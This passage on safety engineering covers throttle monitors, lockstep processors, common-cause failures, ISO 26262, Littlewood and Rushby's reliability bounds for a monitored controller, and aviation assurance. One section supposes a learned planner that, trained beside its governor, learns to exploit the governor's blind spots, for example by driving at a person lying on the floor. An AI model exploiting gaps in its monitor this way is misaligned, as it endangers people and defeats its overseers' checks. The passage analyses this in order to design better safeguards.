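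The monitoring chip has the correct answer, 84, in its own memory, but it receives 212. If it sends a question every 40 milliseconds and cuts the power at the third wrong answer, it acts about 120 milliseconds after the fault. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.7 metres in that time. The fuel stops, and a spring returns the throttle to nearly closed. US federal rules require a light vehicle's throttle to return to idle within one second if any single part of its control system comes loose.

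If a bug in the cruise control requested 168 newton-metres while the multiplier was working correctly, level 2 would calculate the correct limit of 60 and cut the torque. The monitoring chip would detect no fault, because the processor would answer every question correctly. For the same reason, level 3 would not catch a mistake in level 2's table of limits, such as 200 entered instead of 60.

The guidelines also require the car to test its redundant shutdown paths in every driving cycle, the period between starting and stopping the engine, because a broken connection could otherwise go unnoticed until it is needed. A fault is first treated as an "assumed defect" and becomes a "confirmed defect" only if it persists or recurs. Designers choose a response for each stage, such as limiting torque first. They may stop the engine only when no other response would keep the car controllable, since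 losing power in fast traffic is also dangerous.

Carmakers revised such designs as they learned more. In *Electronic Throttle Control*, Mauser and Thurner describe a study at Siemens that estimated how often its throttle unit would fail in ways that endanger people and how often it would fail in ways that only put the car out of service. The engineers then proposed a slightly different architecture to the German car industry's association.

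### Watchdogs

The monitoring chip in E-Gas is an elaborate watchdog. A basic watchdog timer detects a program that has crashed or frozen, but not one stuck in a loop that includes the instruction that restarts the timer.

AUTOSAR's *Specification of Health Monitoring* (2024) describes a more thorough form of monitoring. Programmers place checkpoints in the code, and the program reports each one it reaches. The monitor can then check whether a checkpoint recurs at the right rate, whether the time between two checkpoints is within limits, and whether the program reaches checkpoints in the right order.

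Suppose the cart's governor has one checkpoint after reading the scanner, one after comparing the distances and one after sending its permission to the motor drive. If a fault makes the processor jump from the first to the third, the monitor can detect the wrong order and stop the cart. With only the last checkpoint, the monitor would miss the jump. More checkpoints catch more of these faults, but each one takes some processing time. Even a full set would not catch an error in the braking formula, because the program would still reach every checkpoint in order and on time.

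### Lockstep cores and memory correction

A lockstep processor has two cores that run the same instructions on the same data while a circuit compares their outputs. Many designs run the second core a few clock cycles behind the first, so that a brief electrical disturbance hits the two at different points in the program.

Lockstep catches random faults inside a core, whether permanent or momentary. It would expose the stuck multiplier bit within a few clock cycles of the first wrong result, whereas the monitoring chip needed about 120 milliseconds. The comparison shows that the cores disagree but not which one is right, so the system usually restarts the processor or stops the machine. Some railway systems use three computers so that two can outvote a faulty third.

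Comparing the outputs of two lockstep cores does not reveal errors in their program, because both cores run the same program and produce the same wrong result. If the braking formula gives the cart a stopping distance of half a metre instead of one metre, both cores calculate half a metre and the comparison finds no fault. Marketing material sometimes describes lockstep as "redundant processing", which is accurate only for the hardware.

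Both cores also read the same memory, so lockstep does not catch a number that changes while in storage. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data, commonly eight for every 64 bits, which let it correct any single flipped bit in that group and detect any two. In an earlier example, one flipped bit turned a stored gap of 1,310 millimetres into 5,406, and error-correcting memory would change it back. Three or more flips in one group may escape detection. The memory also does not detect the error if the program writes 5,406 by mistake, because it calculates the check bits from the number it receives.

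### Safety islands

The chips that run large neural networks have too many circuits to duplicate in full. Designers may instead set aside a safety island, a small area of the chip with its own processor cores, usually running in lockstep, and its own memory, clock and power supply. The island can run a governor or monitor the rest of the chip for processors that freeze, overheat or deliver results late.

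An island costs less than a second chip and can exchange data with the main processors much faster. But it shares their package and circuit board, so a cracked chip or a failed cooling fan can disable the island and the processors together. Builders who need protection against such faults can add a microcontroller elsewhere on the board to supervise the island.

### Two channels with a shared cause

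Suppose a cart has two protective channels, each a complete path from a sensor through a computer to the brake. Either channel can stop the cart. Each fails dangerously once per million hours on average, a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Technicians test both channels every 1,000 hours and repair whatever has failed.

If the failures are independent, each channel has a chance of about one in 1,000 of failing between tests. The chance that both fail in the same period is about one in a million. Spread over the 1,000 hours, this gives

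λ²T = (10⁻⁶)² × 1,000 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Now suppose that 2 percent of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both at once. Engineers call this fraction β. The shared causes contribute

βλ = 0.02 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

The cart loses its protection about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. The shared causes contribute about 20 times as much to that rate as the independent failures, although they account for only one failure in 50. The rate is in the SIL 3 range, but would have been in the SIL 4 range with the independent failures alone.

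| Design | Independent failures per hour | Shared-cause failures per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, tested every 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Two channels, tested every 100 hours | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.01 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Three identical channels, tested every 1,000 hours | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Two channels, shared fraction cut to 1 percent | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

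Halving the shared fraction, β, nearly halves the total, while testing ten times as often or adding a third channel barely changes it. β is the least certain number in the calculation. Engineers usually estimate it from a checklist of precautions, because double failures happen too rarely on one machine to count.

Typical shared causes on the cart include:

- Power: a surge from the charger damages both computers.
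- Sensors: both channels read the same scanner, and its lens is dirty.
- Requirements: two separate teams write the two programs from one document, which assumes a dry floor.
- Software updates: an overnight update installs the wrong pallet weight in both channels, on every cart in the fleet.

Separate regulators and a second type of sensor reduce the first two. The last two are systematic faults with no natural rate per hour, so they don't fit the calculation well. If both channels run the same program, they share all of its errors, so β is 100 percent for those errors and the second channel gives no protection against them.

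Engineers have many chances to make such mistakes when writing requirements. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, a US government study of throttle control in hybrid cars, Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2019) derived 8 safety goals and 260 safety requirements. If a requirement is wrong, every channel built to it has the same fault. Requirements can also go out of date. Cutting the fuel stops a petrol engine, but in most hybrids an electric motor can still drive the wheels, so a safety controller that cuts only fuel and air can no longer shut down the drive completely.

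### Splitting a safety requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, has its own grades, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs). They run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers set the level by judging how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could keep control. The label QM, for quality management, means that ordinary good development is enough.

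When programs with different grades share a computer, the standard offers two choices. The maker can develop all the software to the highest grade, or show that the lower-graded programs cannot disturb the higher-graded ones. The standard calls this second condition freedom from interference. AUTOSAR lists the four kinds of interference that the maker has to consider and provides a mechanism for each:

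| Interference | Example on the cart | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The planner overwrites the stopping distance | Separate memory areas |
| Timing | The planner uses up the governor's processor time | Time limits for each task |
| Execution | The governor's code runs in the wrong order | Checkpoints |
| Exchange of information | An old scanner message arrives again | Message counters and checksums |

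A checksum is a number calculated from a message's contents so that the receiver can detect most accidental changes. The memory and timing mechanisms work only where designers turn them on. In AUTOSAR's operating system, programs in the "trusted" class may run with unrestricted access to memory and no enforced time limit, so labelling the planner trusted would remove much of the governor's protection. AUTOSAR also warns that engineers can still build unsafe systems from its components.

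Freedom from interference keeps one program from disturbing another. The standard requires more when a maker divides one strict requirement between two channels and develops each to a lower grade. The maker may split an ASIL D requirement into C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. Each channel must be able to meet the safety requirement by itself, and the maker must show that the two are sufficiently independent. Two B channels that share a scanner would therefore not qualify without further protection against a scanner fault. The whole function must still meet the level D targets for random hardware failures.

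The split into D plus QM is the attractive option for a machine with a learned planner, because the planner can remain an ordinary program. But the governor must then meet the whole safety requirement at the strictest grade, because even good driving by the planner does not count toward it.

According to *EGAS Architecture Concept*, the E-Gas design is suitable up to ASIL B, but for ASIL C and D, two processors with diagnostics and four switches that can cut the output are preferable. Small manufacturers may find it easier to buy such hardware than to develop it. Fraunhofer IVI's *TÜV-Certified Generic ASIL-C Control Units* describes a ready-made control unit with inputs and outputs certified for ASIL C, and a separate QM area for less critical functions.

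### An AI computer and its safety controller

Developers have also applied the three levels to driverless vehicles. dSPACE, a German maker of test equipment for vehicle electronics, sells the MicroAutoBox III, a computer that engineers install in prototype vehicles to test new control software on public roads. Its safety concept has three layers based on E-Gas. The first contains the control algorithms and the functions that read sensors and drive outputs, and is the same as an application with no safety features. The layers above it do the monitoring, so developers can keep changing the driving software and still have it checked during early road tests.

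E-Gas cannot be used unchanged in a driverless vehicle, because its level 2 compares the engine's torque with the position of the pedal, and a driverless vehicle's speed requests come from the AI computer instead. Under the E-Gas guidelines, the sender of a request is responsible for its content, while the receiver checks that the message is intact and recent. That works when the sender is another checked control unit. But if the cart's planner has misclassified a kneeling worker as open floor, its request for two metres per second can still have a valid checksum and the latest counter value, and the motor can carry it out correctly.

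The safety controller therefore needs information from a source other than the planner. On the cart, the AI computer can recognise pallets, choose the route and propose a speed. The safety microcontroller runs the governor, using distances directly from the scanner. It can also send test questions to the AI computer, as in E-Gas, and start a controlled stop if the computer fails to answer correctly, before the planner's requests become erratic. A scanner fault could still make both the planner and the governor fail, unless one of them has a second sensor.

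Removing power is a good last resort for the cart, but a car whose engine has stopped still needs someone to steer it to the side of the road. E-Gas could leave that to the driver, but a driverless car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers nearly 28 metres every second after the AI computer fails. Its safety controller has to steer and brake on its own, using sensors and power that still work after the fault, so it is larger and more complicated than the chip that cuts a throttle. *EGAS Architecture Concept* advises car engineers to study aircraft, whose designers have long had to keep control systems working after a failure.

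## What failure rate can be claimed for a program, a governor and the two together

A warehouse company buying a thousand carts may ask how often one will fail to brake for a worker. The maker can test the planner and count its failures, but testing supports only modest claims about the failure rate. To make a stronger claim, the maker has to combine the planner's test results with a different kind of claim about the governor.

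### What testing can show

If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To claim with 99 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, engineers must see a failure-free run so long that a program with that rate would have had only a 1 percent chance of completing it. The run has to last

T = ln(100)/λ ≈ 4.6/λ

| Claimed failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines |
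|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,250 years | 5 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

The last row is the target for the most critical aircraft functions. A large fleet makes the first row easy and the second conceivable, but only under the strict conditions listed in *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on judging software by running it. The software version must stay the same throughout, the machines must meet the same mix of situations as in later use, and somebody must notice every failure. If the cart's maker retrains the planner every week, a thousand carts running day and night collect only 168,000 hours on each version, which supports a claimed failure rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

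In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one published experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program's chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would reach 10⁻⁹ after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

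Later bugs take longer to find because the ones that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also conclude that, for someone who starts with no opinion about a program, t hours without a failure give even odds of another t hours without one, so a thousand hours without a failure are weak evidence that the program will run for a million more.

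A maker's record with earlier products gives only limited support for a claim about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the observer should still allow one chance in twelve that the next product will fall short.

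For protection that acts only occasionally, engineers count demands, the occasions when it has to act, instead of hours. To show with 99 percent confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands, they need about 4,600 tests without a failure. For one failure in 10,000, they need about 46,000. Nuclear engineers have done this kind of testing.

### Why two failure rates do not multiply

Another way to arrive at a very small failure rate is to multiply two larger ones. If two programs each fail on one demand in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail together on one demand in a million. Butler and Finelli illustrate the appeal of this with three versions of a program, each failing once in a million executions, and a majority vote deciding the output. At one execution per second, the system failure rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour if the failures are independent. If they are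 not, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on average on 0.07 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs with that failure rate would fail together on about one in two million inputs. Shared failures were so much more common than independence predicts that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99 percent confidence level.

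Two programs can fail together because their programmers made the same mistake. They may also fail together when the mistakes differ, because some demands are harder to handle than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each program fails on one hard demand in ten and never on an easy one. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. If their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on one hard demand in 100, which is one demand in 10,000 overall. That is a hundred times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would suggest.

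The second program in this example still cuts failures by a factor of ten. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) accept in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that different versions can bring large benefits, and mention the good record of Airbus flight controls, which use them. But an assessor cannot tell how large the benefit is for a particular pair of programs without knowing how difficulty varies across the demands.

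More testing does not settle whether two programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours and both fail together once in 100,000 hours. In a year of testing, the engineers would probably see no joint failure. If they took this as evidence of independence, they would multiply the two rates and claim a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour when the true rate was 10⁻⁵. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates where engineers need it, though they can expose dependence between fairly unreliable programs.

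Extra versions also used to be expensive, but language models have made them cheap. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program from one specification. The lower cost does not make the hard inputs any easier, and versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than versions from separate teams.

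### A complex channel beside a simple one

The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England posed this problem in the early 1990s. Its primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, which shuts down the reactor, tests its own hardware and manages the spare parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement allowed one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, but it can also shut down the reactor on its own.

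Littlewood, who had worked on the assessment, noticed that assessors can make different kinds of claim about the two systems. The complex system will fail sometimes, and testing can show how often. The simple one may have no design faults at all, though an assessor can only give a probability that this is so. Littlewood and Rushby used this idea to derive a bound on the probability that the whole system fails.

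Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. On a randomly chosen demand, A fails with probability pA. B is "perfect" if it would never fail on any demand, however long it ran, and pB is the probability that it is imperfect. Leaving out random hardware failures, which engineers can treat separately, there are four cases:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works on this demand | System works | System works |
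| A fails on this demand | System works | System may fail |

The system can fail only in the last case. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst there, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

The final step can multiply the two probabilities because imperfection is a property of the whole program, while failure happens on a particular demand. Multiplying was a mistake for two ordinary programs because, in the example with hard demands, learning that one has failed reveals that the demand is hard and raises the other's chance of failing from one in 1,000 to one in ten. A's failure does not change whether B contains a fault, because B either had one before the demand arrived or did not. So if pA and pB are known numbers, A's failure on this demand gives no further information about B's imperfection.

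The bound treats B as useless if B has any fault that matters, even on only one demand in a million. This pessimistic assumption makes it unnecessary to know how often the two channels would fail on the same demands.

"Perfect" must also mean more than "proved correct". A governor proved correct for dry floors is still imperfect if it is used on a wet ramp, so a proof is evidence that pB is small. One genuine failure in the final tests disproves perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say the builders must then replace the whole channel instead of patching it and keeping the claim.

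### Causes that affect both channels

An assessor does not know pA and pB exactly and has to estimate them. The estimates may be linked, because a failure of A in testing might suggest that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate number, C, the probability of a fault common to both. If there is one, they assume that the system certainly fails. The bound becomes

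P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are now the assessor's average estimates, excluding the common faults. In the example, C is 10⁻⁵, PA is 10⁻³ and PB is 10⁻². PA × PB is also 10⁻⁵, so the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Showing that rate with 99 percent confidence by testing the whole system would take about 230,000 failure-free demands, compared with 4,600 for channel A alone.

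| C | PA | PB | Bound on failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

PA × PB is a thousand times smaller in the third row than in the first, but the bound only halves. Shared causes dominate here, as they do between hardware channels. British nuclear guidance advises against claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, and Littlewood and Rushby use that limit for C. They think assessors could plausibly justify 10⁻⁷ for the common faults alone, but C must also cover any remaining link between the assessor's two estimates, so they concede that their method may be too crude for systems that need extremely low failure rates.

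### A governor that checks every request

The cart's planner drives all the time, so its failures have an hourly rate. Littlewood and Rushby adapt the bound to such machines, with a monitor that watches the main controller:

missed interventions per hour ≤ M1 + FA × PB1

FA is the rate at which the main controller does something dangerous. PB1 is the probability that the governor is imperfect, meaning that it could miss a danger. M1 is the rate of missed interventions caused by parts that both the controller and the governor rely on, such as the cart's scanner.

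If the planner makes one dangerous request every 1,000 hours, FA is 10⁻³. With PB1 at 10⁻³ and M1 at 10⁻⁷, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A thousand carts running day and night would make about 8,800 dangerous requests a year, and under this bound at most about ten of them would get through.

That figure is an average over two different outcomes, because every cart runs the same governor program. The program has a 99.9 percent probability of being perfect, in which case the fleet has about one missed intervention a year, from shared parts. Otherwise the program has a fault, and the bound allows it to miss all 8,800 interventions. A company that buys one fleet gets one of these outcomes, while an insurer covering many differently governed machines could rely on the average with more confidence.

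### The price of false interventions

False interventions are a danger that the machine did not have before it had a governor. The matching bound is

false interventions per hour ≤ M2 + FB2 × PB2

M2 is the rate from shared parts, PB2 is the probability that the governor is imperfect in this respect, and FB2 is its rate of false interventions if it is imperfect. The main controller's reliability is not in the formula, so a better planner does not reduce false interventions as counted here.

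Littlewood and Rushby suggest that PB2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if false interventions have serious consequences and testing has not put an upper bound on FB2. If failure-free testing supports 10⁻³ for FB2, 10⁻³ may be enough for PB2 too.

To weigh the two errors against each other, they multiply each rate by the worst cost of one such error, c1 for a missed intervention and c2 for a false one:

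risk per hour ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2 × PB2)

A nearly perfect governor prevents almost all the dangerous actions counted in FA, so it is worth having on this measure if c1 × FA exceeds c2 times its rate of false interventions. If hitting a worker is 10,000 times as bad as a pointless stop, the cart's governor reduces total risk even at nearly ten pointless stops an hour, although the warehouse would probably switch it off long before that. The safer the main controller already is, the fewer false interventions its governor can make and still be worth having. If an aircraft program does something dangerous once in ten million hours, and a false intervention would be just as bad, the aircraft is safer without a governor unless the governor intervenes falsely less than once in ten million hours.

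### Two monitors on airliners

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340-600 with 311 people on board was eleven hours into a flight from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines lost power and ran down. A few minutes later, a second engine began to lose power. It recovered after the crew opened valves that let the engines draw fuel from other tanks, according to the synopsis in *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2007), from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. The aircraft landed at Amsterdam on three engines, and nobody was hurt.

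The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but too little in the tanks that fed those engines. Two computers managed the transfers between tanks, and whichever seemed healthier took charge. Littlewood and Rushby explain that there were known faults in both. The one in charge worked out the right pump commands but could not send them. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that automatic transfer from the centre tank had stopped three hours into the flight.

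A separate device also measured the fuel and could raise a low-level warning. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not count them as failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data. If so, a precaution against false alarms blocked a warning that was needed. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, recommended letting the separate device raise the warning at any time.

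Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored for fuel in the wrong tanks rather than for a low tank. Misplaced fuel would have shown up early in the flight, whereas a low tank is a late sign of trouble. Monitoring for it also seems unlikely to cause false alarms, and a false alarm would have done little harm because the pilots would have worked through a checklist.

American Airlines Flight 903 had the opposite problem. On 12 May 1997, its Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls, in which the wings lost much of their lift. A monitor on one of the data links between the aircraft's instruments treated any roll rate reading above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign of a faulty link. The aircraft really did roll that fast in the stalls, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while as they were trying to regain control.

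This monitor did what its designers required, and a proof of its code would have succeeded, but they were wrong to treat a high roll rate as a reliable sign of a broken link. Littlewood and Rushby call the match between the monitored property and the real event its fidelity. They argue that an assessor cannot include fidelity in the probability of perfection, because it varies from one occasion to the next. For example, the 40-degree rule worked in normal flight but failed in a stall. An assessor therefore has to estimate separately how often the property fails to match the event. For Flight 903, they doubt that the monitor had a better property to use, and suggest a more fault-tolerant data link or added check codes instead.

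The cart's governor also relies on such a property. It uses "an object is inside the stopping distance" as a proxy for "the cart is about to hit a person", but the object may be a sheet of plastic wrap.

### Whether a probability of imperfection can be known

Testing gives a fairly direct estimate of PA. PB is harder to interpret, since a particular governor either has a fault or does not. Littlewood and Rushby interpret PB as the share of imperfect programs among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same task with the same methods. Nobody can collect such a set, so in practice PB expresses an expert's belief.

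Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such numbers. Gaining that experience from a track record would take a long time. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no prior opinion would have to know that 98 comparable governors were all perfect to justify 10⁻² for the next one, and that 998 were to justify 10⁻³.

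Experience with aircraft software doesn't settle the question either. In the lecture slides *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby says that a program's failure rate is at most the probability that it is imperfect multiplied by its failure rate if it is imperfect. He then gives two readings of aviation's record. In the first, software had not caused any airliner to crash, and the industry's development standards may have pushed the probability of imperfection below 10⁻⁹. In the second, several software incidents suggest a failure rate nearer 10⁻⁷, and the standards and testing together may have achieved that rate with a probability of imperfection of 10⁻⁴. Rushby writes that he does not know which reading is true, and they differ by a factor of 100,000 in the probability of imperfection, which is the number an assessor needs.

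Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later tried to make the estimate easier by removing the need to judge how beliefs about the two channels are linked. Their rule is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. If an assessor is 95 percent sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 percent sure that pB is, the assessor can be at least 85 percent sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. But the doubts matter more than that small number, because both claims could be wrong together with a probability of up to 5 percent. If nothing limits pA and pB in that case, the overall chance of failure could be as high as about 0.05.

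Even an endless series of successful tests may not raise confidence that B is perfect, because a program that fails extremely rarely would produce the same results. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) report this result from their earlier work. It applies when the assessor states only a few prior beliefs and the calculation fills in the rest as pessimistically as it can.

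For most purposes a user would not care which of the two it was. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some small limit ε. With pB now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

One example is a reactor that might need its protection twice a year for 50 years. If ε is 10⁻⁴, a quasi-perfect channel has a 99 percent chance of handling all 100 demands without failure. But if pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², the system bound is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is weaker than the bound perfection would give. With an ε of 10⁻⁶, the bound falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

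Showing an ε of 10⁻⁶ by testing alone would take about 4.6 million failure-free demands. That is not feasible for a reactor's full protection system, but it may be for a cart's governor, because its calculation is short. A computer that simulates 1,000 emergencies a second would finish in under an hour and a half. The simulated emergencies would have to occur in the same proportions as real ones, and something other than the governor's own formula would have to judge each result.

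The probability of imperfection is therefore best treated as an assessor's stated judgement of how much trust a proof deserves. For a small, proved governor, 10⁻² seems cautious, but there is almost no experience to support a claim of 10⁻⁶.

### A planner trained beside its governor

Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication assumes that the governor's imperfection has no bearing on how often the main controller fails. That is plausible if separate teams build the two, but less so if a learned planner was trained with the governor switched on, because the governor then helped to shape the planner's behaviour. Littlewood and Rushby leave adaptive controllers to future work, so the point about learned planners is an inference from their proof.

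Suppose the planner learns in a simulator that rewards fast deliveries and deducts points whenever the governor brakes, but does not score collisions separately. The planner learns to keep its distance from people the governor can detect. But if the governor cannot detect someone lying on the floor, the planner loses no points for driving at them, and it earns a reward if that route is faster. Over millions of practice runs, the planner can find such gaps, much as repeated requests expose the errors in an unreliable check.

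The dangerous requests would then cluster where the governor fails to detect them. The bound fails because the planner makes more dangerous requests when the governor is imperfect. Clustering alone would not break it, since the bound already assumes that an imperfect governor misses every dangerous request. Suppose the planner makes 10⁻³ dangerous requests per hour after training with a perfect governor and 10⁻¹ after training with a flawed one, and the probability of a flaw is 10⁻³. The planner's average rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻³ per hour, and multiplying it by the probability of a flaw gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The correct calculation multiplies that probability by the rate for a flawed governor, 10⁻¹, and gives 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is about 90 times higher.

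Training can also have the opposite effect. If the simulator deducts points for collisions, the planner loses the most points where the governor fails to brake, and may learn to be especially careful there. If the simulator deducts nothing for braking, the planner may learn to rely on the governor for all caution, which raises FA even when the governor is perfect. A failure rate measured before such training no longer applies.

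The maker can limit the problem by training the planner without the governor and then freezing its design, which restores the separation that the proof needs, except for shared causes of failure such as the scanner. Otherwise, testers have to measure FA after training by comparing the planner's requests with the simulated people's true positions. Counting only the governor's interventions would leave out the dangerous requests it misses. A high count of dangerous requests would also suggest a flaw in the governor, so the assessor would have to raise PB1 as well, rather than multiply the new FA by the old PB1. Retraining on records from the working fleet makes the planner depend on the governor again, because those records include every time the governor braked or failed to brake when it should have.

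## The assurance argument in aviation

Aviation regulators limit how often each dangerous failure may occur and check that limit against the failure rates of physical parts. For software, they require evidence about how it was developed, and they require more evidence when a failure could do more harm. They don't require aircraft manufacturers to estimate the probability that a program is imperfect. A governor can reduce the evidence required for the main controller, but only to a fixed minimum that learned components struggle to meet.

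### Where the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from

For large aeroplanes, the argument follows the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, such as holding its pitch or displaying its airspeed, and work out what happens if each function stops or goes wrong. They grade each of these failure conditions by its worst effect. The top grade, catastrophic, normally means the loss of the aircraft with multiple deaths. Each catastrophic condition may occur on average no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

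The figure goes back to Concorde. British regulators wanted all its catastrophic failure conditions together to occur no more than once in ten million flight hours. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an opinion piece in an aviation magazine, explains such a target from the accident record of the 1970s. There were about four accidents per million hours, and aircraft systems accounted for perhaps a tenth of them, or four per ten million hours. A target of one per ten million was therefore an improvement. Adding up the rates of every catastrophic condition was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 of them and gave each an equal share:

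10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Littlewood and Rushby derive the same number another way. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten catastrophic conditions each, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives any one condition about a 1 percent chance of occurring during the fleet's lifetime. Together, the 100 conditions would cause one catastrophe on average over that time.

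The most popular airliners fly far more than that. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each accumulates 15 million hours a year, so if every condition were at its limit, the fleet would average 1.5 catastrophes a year. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, which is evidence for the whole method more than for the number, and it does not treat the limit as a goal for accident rates. A calculated rate of up to three times the limit may be accepted because data on component failures is imprecise, but even a rate below the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

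### The rule against single failures

Under FAA rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is. A manufacturer cannot comply by calculating that a component fails only once in ten billion hours. The FAA allows two exceptions. One is a failure so physically implausible that any experienced engineer would rule it out, and the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue this. The other is a failure that would be catastrophic only in operating or weather conditions whose probability is extremely remote.

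The rule is strict because any set of failures counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. The FAA's examples of shared causes include lost power, mistakes in requirements and sensors that supply several systems. The agency tells engineers to look specifically for events that could damage both a system and its safeguard. If an autopilot and its governor both rely on one sensor, a fault in that sensor is a single failure, even if both programs are perfect.

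A governor can also stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose the circuit that lets a monitor disconnect a faulty channel fails once in a million hours, and technicians test it every 1,000 hours. Just before each test, the chance that it has failed is 10⁻³, the most the FAA normally accepts for such a hidden failure. The monitored channel may then fail dangerously no more than about once in a million hours, to keep the combined rate to 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

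If the circuit is tested every ten hours instead, the chance of a hidden failure falls to 10⁻⁵. By multiplication alone, the channel could then fail once in 10,000 hours. But where a hidden failure can last more than one flight, the FAA also limits the remaining risk to about 10⁻⁵ per hour, so that one unnoticed fault does not leave the aircraft depending on an unreliable part.

### From severity to development level

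These calculations work for relays and circuits because engineers can count how often they fail. For complex software, the FAA accepts that testing every state may be impossible. Manufacturers can instead use development assurance, a disciplined process intended to prevent and find errors. The process is more rigorous when a malfunction could do more harm. The software standard DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, defines five levels. The table combines them with the FAA's limits.

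| Worst effect of a failure | Average rate per flight hour, at most about | Software level | DO-178C objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | No structural requirement |
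| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | No structural requirement |

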